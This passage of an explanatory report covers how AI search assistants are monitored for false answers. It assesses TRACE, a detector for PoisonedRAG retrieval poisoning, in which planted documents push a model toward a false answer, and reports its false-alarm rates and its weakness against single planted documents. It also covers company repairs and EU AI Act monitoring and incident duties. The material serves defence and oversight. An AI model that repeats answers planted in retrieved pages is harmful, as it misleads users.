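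### Detecting poisoned documents automatically

A program that recognised planted text before the model answered would remove most of this delay. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built one called TRACE. In the PoisonedRAG attack, several planted documents all push the model toward the same false answer, and TRACE looks for this pattern.

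TRACE assumes that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It then measures how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) in the retrieved documents affects the probability of that opening:

influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken at xᵢ.

Here x is the document in the numerical form that the model processes, xᵢ is the part for token i, and y is the opening. A high value means that a small change to the token would change the probability a lot. The program proceeds in two rounds:

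1. It takes the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that recurs in at least four documents.
2. It puts each of those phrases in place of the opening and measures influence again. If a token from the phrase is among the three most influential in at least three documents, TRACE raises an alarm.

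Chen and colleagues tested these settings with three small open models on three sets of questions.

| Documents retrieved | Poisoned documents among them | Alarms on poisoned sets | Alarms on clean sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 58% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 85% |
| 5 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 13% |

The 88% comes from an extreme case in which the attacker wrote every document the model received. With ten or twenty documents, TRACE caught nearly all the attacks, but mainly because it raised alarms about nearly everything. With five documents, an alarm was 6.7 times as likely for a poisoned set as for a clean one. That ratio fell to 1.7 with ten documents and 1.2 with twenty. ChatGPT consults more than twenty pages for an average question. TRACE also took longer with more documents, going from about four seconds per question with five to 50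 seconds with twenty.

The thresholds stayed at four and three documents as the number of documents grew, so harmless words had more chances to recur often enough to reach them. Chen and colleagues say users would have to recalibrate the thresholds for each number of documents. Recalibrating would presumably reduce the false alarms, but all the results for ten and twenty documents use the original thresholds.

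When only one document in five was poisoned, TRACE raised an alarm no more often than it did for clean documents. Lowering both thresholds to two raised the alarm rate from 10% to 68%, but TRACE identified the attacker's answer in fewer than 8% of those cases, so something else in the documents probably triggered most of the alarms. This weakness matters on the open web, where a single planted article or comment can be enough for an attack. The researchers say they have not validated TRACE against attacks of this kind.

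Agreement among honest documents can also trigger an alarm. On 17 sets of clean documents, each with at least three documents supporting the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39%. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because TRACE detects agreement and cannot check whether the answer is true. A genuine news story that every outlet reports in similar words could look much like an attack.

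Even the best false alarm rate in the table would overwhelm the people handling the alarms. Suppose one question in 1,000 retrieves five poisoned documents. Out of 100,000 questions, TRACE would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag about 13,100, so roughly one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend TRACE as a first screen before a closer check. With five poisoned documents, TRACE also identified the attacker's answer 81% of the time, so whoever does the closer check would often know what to look for. A rival method, RAGForensics, starts only after someone doubts an answer. TRACE was faster and detected at least as many poisoned sets, but the comparison leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't show which is the better detector.

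Monitoring an agent's actions has worked better so far, since OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model missed only cases that the company judged minor. A monitor can check whether posting a file somewhere breaks a rule, but it has no similar rule for deciding whether a fitness tracker exists.

### Repairing an answer and repairing its cause

A company can quickly correct a wrong answer once it knows about it, but the correction may leave the system just as likely to make other mistakes. NPR shared the queries that had failed in its July 2026 test with Microsoft, and those queries stopped producing an AI summary. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them "continuously".

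Microsoft's change probably helped anyone who typed those exact questions, since AI summaries had done worse in the test than ordinary search results. But NPR doesn't report whether a reworded question still produced a false summary, or whether Microsoft changed anything that would affect summaries about the next false story.

Google's statement is harder to interpret because a search-based answer can improve without the company fixing anything, as many did after Full Fact published its corrections. An updated response may reflect work by Google or fact-checkers, or ordinary variation between runs. To find out whether a company has fixed the cause, a tester could reword the question, ask it in another language and then try a new false claim of the same kind.

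Companies have four main repairs available, and they act on different parts of the failure.

| Repair | What it changes | Speed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the source | Exposure through that site | Fast | The same claim appears elsewhere |
| Change the prompt | How the model searches or treats what it finds | Fast | The model follows the instruction unevenly, or other answers change |
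| Withdraw the feature for some questions | Whether the system answers at all | Fast | Reworded questions get through, and users lose good answers |
| Retrain the model | How the model treats what it finds, and what it knows without searching | Slow | New claims appear after training, and the new model has faults of its own |

Blocking a website works best when it is the only source of a false claim, but the Russian claims that the Pravda network spread came from many sites. Blocking a large forum also removes honest posts. Prompt changes such as xAI's reach every user at once, but each change needs its own test because it can affect unrelated answers.

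Withdrawing the feature is the surest way to stop a particular kind of failure while engineers look for the cause. Google withdrew its feature for whole categories of questions after the 2024 launch. Microsoft's change, as NPR describes it, covered only the queries that had failed.

Retraining can make a model more resistant to content it has not seen before, as OpenAI hoped when it retrained the agent in its Atlas browser. It can also supply facts: according to NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that adding fact checks to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims. This helps with old stories that keep coming back, but not in the first two days of a new one, before anyone has written the fact check.

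Whichever repair a company chooses, it can add the failed question and several rewordings to its regular checks to see whether the fault returns. If the agent has a memory, the company also needs to delete what the agent saved from any blocked page, because blocking the page doesn't remove it.

### Who has to monitor

In the United States, the NIST report describes the field but imposes no duties. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation produced it after reviewing 87 papers and holding three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that they had no accepted standards to monitor against, and they were often unsure what to measure or what to do when they detected something odd. Rao and colleagues list "who monitors?" among the unsettled questions.

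Several companies may each see only part of a system. DuckDuckGo knows which pages its Search Assist retrieves, while the companies that supply its models generally keep the weights to themselves. TRACE needs both the pages and the weights. The NIST report quotes earlier research that found developers don't know how customers use their models unless those customers monitor the use and share what they learn.

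The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor AI systems after release, but only high-risk ones. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements (Holistic AI's *Article 72* reproduces the text). High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as biometric identification and the administration of justice.

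The starting date is not entirely clear. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing the articles on monitoring and incident reports. Those articles follow the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the amendment brought these duties forward for AI in some regulated products.

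The monitoring duties already formally apply, but they may require little in practice before December 2027, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives three deadlines:

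| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |

Every deadline starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so the deadlines don't make the next check happen sooner. A company that audits its system quarterly could discover an incident two months after it happened and still report it on time.

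Under the same article, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. For a system that reads the web, this protects only part of the evidence, because the page that caused the incident belongs to someone else, who may edit or delete it the same day. Investigators will often depend on the provider having saved a copy of what the system retrieved.

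Most of the failures described so far would probably not trigger these duties, since a chatbot that recommends a fake shop is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large search engines, but the duty to send it incident reports under Article 73 still covers only high-risk systems. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The chapter containing this requirement has applied since August 2025, but it does not require routine checks of whether a search assistant's answers are true.

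### Limits on outside monitors

Newspapers, charities and researchers have found many of the documented failures without access to the most informative records. They can ask a chatbot questions and read its citations, but they can't see the other pages it retrieved or how many users asked the same thing. They can therefore measure how often it fails on their own questions, but not how many real users encounter those failures.

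The companies' logs would fill these gaps, but companies have legitimate reasons to withhold them. People tell chatbots about their health, money and families. According to Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, because the times and details of an agent's actions can identify the person it was working for.

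Companies could publish totals instead, such as how many answers cited each website each day. An outsider could then notice that an unknown news site had gone from no citations to 50,000 overnight. But the totals wouldn't show whether the answers repeated the site's story or debunked it. Totals for categories small enough to reveal a rare failure may also identify individual users. The NIST report cites earlier work on this trade-off between privacy and granularity.

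Without such data, the public record of failures depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover. One workshop participant made this complaint about incident monitoring, and existing incident databases each use their own criteria. An AI system's false claim that a president died of rabies gets into the news within days, but a chatbot may misstate the cancellation fee on a phone contract for months without anyone writing about it.
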